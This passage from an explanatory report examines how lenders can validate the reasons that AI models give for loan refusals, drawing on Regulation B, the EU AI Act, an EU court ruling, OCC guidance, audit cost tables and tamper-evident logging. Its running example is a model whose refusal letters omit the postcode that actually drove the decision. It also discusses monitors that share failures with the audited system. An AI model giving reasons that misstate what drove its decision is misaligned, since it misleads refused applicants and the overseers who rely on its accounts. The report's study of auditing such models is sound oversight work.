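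Under one provision relevant to the empty deferrals in the Santander study, a lender with enough information to decide may not give "incomplete application" as its reason for refusing. A letter that cites missing documents can therefore be wrong even if it is specific, polite and actionable.

The CFPB used to publish more direct advice about algorithms. In one circular, it warned that lenders using AI often could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023). It withdrew this circular, and an earlier one on refusals by complex algorithms, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the requirement for accurate reasons is still in the commentary.

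Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The EU has amended the Act since adopting it in 2024, so a lender needs to confirm when the article starts to apply to it.

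The EU Court of Justice interpreted a related right under data protection law in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

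That suggestion favours counterfactual explanations, but an accurate counterfactual about the loan applicant's employment would still leave out the role of her postcode. An explanation of how the lender used her data would have to include the postcode.

None of these rules sets a numerical test, such as a minimum faithfulness score or a maximum share of incorrect letters, and neither do two policy documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "explanation accuracy" among its four principles of explainable AI and distinguishes it from the accuracy of the decision, but sets no threshold for it. *Managing Explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, discusses how explanation methods can themselves be inaccurate or unstable. It suggests that regulators could accept some loss of explainability in return for better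 performance if banks manage the risks. That trade-off might justify using a complex model for some purposes, but it doesn't reduce a refused applicant's existing legal rights.

### Giving an applicant reasons

The legal duty applies to each applicant, so the lender can't meet it by showing that most letters are accurate. With the proxy above, sending every letter that passes would give 20 people invalid reasons, and the lender couldn't tell which 20. Holding back a valid letter does much less harm, as long as the lender finishes its check in time. Under Regulation B, it has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant.

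The safer approach is to base the reasons on experiments and use the model only to put them into plain language. For each refusal, the lender changes the facts that could plausibly matter, separately and in combination, and lists those that change the decision. It can then check the letter against this list. Running the original and ten edited versions 20 times each takes 220 runs per applicant. Twenty runs per version can detect only large effects, and the list will omit any influence the lender didn't test.

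Alternatively, the lender can let a scorecard make the decision and check the language model's letter against the scorecard's calculation. The scorecard might still use postcodes unfairly, but the lender would at least know that it used them.

### Choosing cases for human audit

An auditor can use a weaker proxy, because the auditor uses the score only to choose which letters to check. If the auditor has time to check 170 of the 1,000 letters, a random sample would include about 17 invalid ones, while the flagged letters include 80. The proxy is worth using for this even though more than half of its flags are wrong.

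The best pass mark depends on the cost of reviewing a letter, $r$, compared with the cost of missing an invalid one, $m$. If reviewers catch every invalid letter they see, a letter is worth reviewing when its probability of being invalid exceeds $r/m$. If a review costs €20 and a miss costs €500, this threshold is 4%. The flagged letters are then worth reviewing, since each has a 47% chance of being invalid, but the others, at 2.4%, are not. If a miss costs €2,000, the threshold falls to 1%, and the letters that pass are worth reviewing too.

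A proxy that gives graded scores lets the lender choose between pass marks. Three of them could have these results on the same 1,000 letters:

| Pass mark | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reviews | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs €100 | Total cost if a miss costs €500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 98% | 68 | 50 | €6,360 | €26,360 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 170 | 20 | €5,400 | €13,400 |
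| Strict | 95% | 60% | 455 | 5 | €9,600 | €11,600 |

The middle mark is cheapest when a miss costs €100, and the strict one is cheapest when a miss costs €500. Reviewing all 1,000 letters would cost €20,000. The cost of a miss includes harm to the applicant, which is hard to express in money, so the lender should record who chose the figure and why. Someone could easily set the figure by working backwards from the number of reviewers available.

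The assumption that reviewers catch every invalid letter is realistic only if they can change the file and run the model again.

The auditor should also review some letters that the proxy passed. A random sample of 100 would contain two or three invalid letters on average, but there is about a 9% chance that it would contain none. Finding none would therefore show only that the rate of invalid letters among those passed is probably below 3%. Repeating the sample each month would show whether the proxy is starting to miss more of them.

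### Approving a model for use

Approving a model requires stronger evidence than rejecting one because the consequences of a mistaken approval repeat. A model that omits the postcode from its reasons will omit it for every applicant in the same position until somebody notices. Rejecting a good model takes time and costs the lender money, but the lender can test the model again.

The lender has to choose its own limit on the share of invalid letters, for example 2%. A random sample of 149 refusals with no invalid letter would then show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, since $0.98^{149} < 0.05$. The lender has to check each of these letters by experiment, because a proxy's estimate with a margin of 8 points can't distinguish 2% from 10%. At 220 runs each, this takes 32,780 runs, which is a lot for one applicant's letter but reasonable for a decision that affects thousands. The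 lender should still correct any invalid letter it finds, because the limit doesn't allow it to send false reasons to 2% of applicants.

A random sample can also miss a problem that affects few people. If 5% of refusals come from applicants in one small district, the sample of 149 will include only about seven of them. The lender should sample such groups and report their results separately. It should also report how accurate and fair the decisions are. In the Santander study, the text score rose as decision accuracy collapsed, so a bank that approved models by the score alone could have approved a worse one.

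US guidance on model risk is of limited help. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators in April, replaced the main 2011 guidance. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some independence). Under the guidance, banks should still use their own risk management practices to choose controls for such systems. The guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

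The guidance's principles are still useful to a lender. They include validation by people with enough independence and influence to force changes, normally before a model's first use. A bank that extends a model to a new purpose should consider further analysis of that use. It should also validate models it buys, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. The guidance refers to the bank's "established performance thresholds", so the bank chooses the number. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the guidance to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), where it added that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

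The OCC, which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). US agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and links the strength of a bank's controls more to the consequences of failure than to a system's technical sophistication (OCC, 2026).

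According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the next. One factor in the rating is whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal duties such as giving reasons for a refusal. If examiners take "sufficient" to mean only that a rationale exists and covers the required topics, the misleading loan letter would pass, but if they apply Regulation B's standard, they will need evidence that the rationale describes the factors the model used.

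According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework doesn't prescribe a scoring formula and creates no new requirements. A bank therefore can't cite an official pass mark for its proxy and has to defend its own, which is easier if it set the mark before seeing the results.

### The validation file

A validation file records what the lender tested and the uses that the results support. An entry for the loan proxy might look like this:

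| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Detects refusal letters that omit the postcode when it changed the decision; approved only for choosing cases to audit |
| Population | Personal loan applications in English, January to June |
| Model version | Exact version of the lender's model, with its instructions, letter template and sampling settings |
| Grader | Exact version of the LLM judge, with its full prompt and the rule for combining repeated marks |
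| Reference cases | 100 letters known to omit the postcode as a reason and 100 known to give it, with the experiments that established each label |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 80% (95% interval 71% to 87%); specificity 90% (83% to 94%) |
| Results by group | The same rates for each age band, region and type of loan, with the number of letters in each |
| Threshold | Review every letter that scores below 0.6; mark chosen on separate letters, assuming that a miss costs 25 times as much as a review |
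| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the model, instructions, grader or applicants change |

The claim is the most important entry, because if the file lists only "measures faithfulness", a manager could use the result for any of the three decisions. The other entries limit where the result applies. If the lender used several graders, the file should include the range of their results.

Listing the model and its instructions together follows Hansen (2026), *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper on using language models to label text. Hansen validates the model and prompt as a single unit because a prompt may work well with one model and badly with another. The same reasoning applies to an LLM judge and its grading prompt.

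Hansen also proposes a way to validate labels when there is no reliable human benchmark. A model generates new texts from the label, and the label counts as valid if these texts are similar enough to the original. Two preliminary checks catch most of the labelling and generation errors that could cancel out. The generated texts must receive the label they came from, and different labels must produce clearly different texts. However, if the labelling model always swaps "positive" and "negative" and the generating model swaps them back, the labels pass every check even though they are all wrong. Hansen considers such opposite errors very unlikely.

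A lender could use this method to check a judge that labels letters by whether they give the postcode as a reason. The check would test only whether the label fits the letter, so the reference cases in the file still need labels from experiments on the model.

To avoid overstating what a record covers, Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol also attaches three facts to every important record: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. Ghanem and Al-Bander also want reports to give the false-flag rate beside the detection rate wherever someone has measured the auditor's performance. For the loan proxy, a note that the lender had excluded 40 applications because the model returned no letter could change a reader's view of the results, since the model may have been least reliable on those applications.

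An expiry date stops people from relying on an old validation result indefinitely. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC has a similar concern, that a one-off validation may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes with updates and prompts. The six-month limit is arbitrary and matters less than the events that trigger a new validation. It mainly protects against changes that nobody noticed.

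### The case for relying on logs and external checks

A lender might reasonably decide to stop judging the model's rationales and keep better records instead. Software can log the application, the model version, the instructions, the answer and any human approval without relying on the model's descriptions. An auditor can then check what happened even if the rationale is misleading.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can hold an AI system accountable unless its records support an audit. It sets five conditions: the records must show what the system did, show the context, let an auditor decide whether the system followed the rules, identify who or what was responsible, and resist tampering. To meet the last condition, software can give each entry a mathematical fingerprint that depends on the previous entry, so that a later change breaks the chain. In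 the paper's tests, checking actions before they happened and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it without detection. A system's own narrative, such as a loan refusal letter it wrote, gets 0, and logs controlled by its provider get 1. They use similar scales to grade how independent the auditor is and how separate the auditor's technology is from the system's. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If an outside firm paid by the lender (grade 2) uses a completely separate checking method (grade 3) but relies on the model provider's logs (grade 1), the audit gets a 1.

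In one mathematical model, a conventional internal audit that relies on provider logs and uses an auditing agent from the same model family as the audited system finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure depends on assumed values for how often the two systems share a failure and how often the internal team reports what it finds, so it is not a measurement of real audits.

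Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that US regulators have also been asking banks whether they can track and audit AI agents' decisions. The OCC's framework includes keeping records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

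External checks on decisions can find problems that no reader of the letters would notice. If the lender compares applicants who have less than two years in their jobs, it will see that the model refuses those in postcode A and approves those in postcode B. This comparison doesn't use the rationales, so a better letter can't hide the pattern.

However, logs don't record the reasons for a decision. Nian and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on. The loan log would show that the software sent the applicant's whole file to the model and that the model answered "refuse". It would contain her employment history, postcode, credit card and phone number, but it wouldn't show which of them affected the answer.

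A log can show whether a system obeyed some rules but not others. A program can check the rule "The postcode field must not reach the model" if the log includes the exact input. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many other events it contains. The rule "The postcode must not influence the decision" is harder to check, because even a complete log of one decision doesn't show what the model would have done with another postcode. Removing the postcode wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since the applicant's employer or bank branch might reveal roughly where she lives.

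Secure logs can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a check of public web addresses that excluded 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the response. For 74 of these, it had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Each record could have been authentic and tamper-proof but covered only the beginning of the response. A lender's log that truncated long applications would have the same defect and might omit the fact that decided the case.

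Comparing groups of applicants has limits too. People in postcodes A and B may differ in income or debt, so a difference in refusal rates doesn't prove that the postcode caused it. The lender also owes each refused applicant the reasons for her own refusal, and even a proven effect across the group doesn't show whether the postcode mattered in her case. She may have had a bankruptcy that was enough for a refusal.

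Logs are most useful when they make later experiments possible. If the lender keeps the exact application, instructions, settings and model version, it can change the postcode when an applicant appeals and see whether the decision changes. It also needs continued access to that version of the model. If a vendor withdraws it, the lender will still have a record of the refusal, but nobody will be able to test what caused it.
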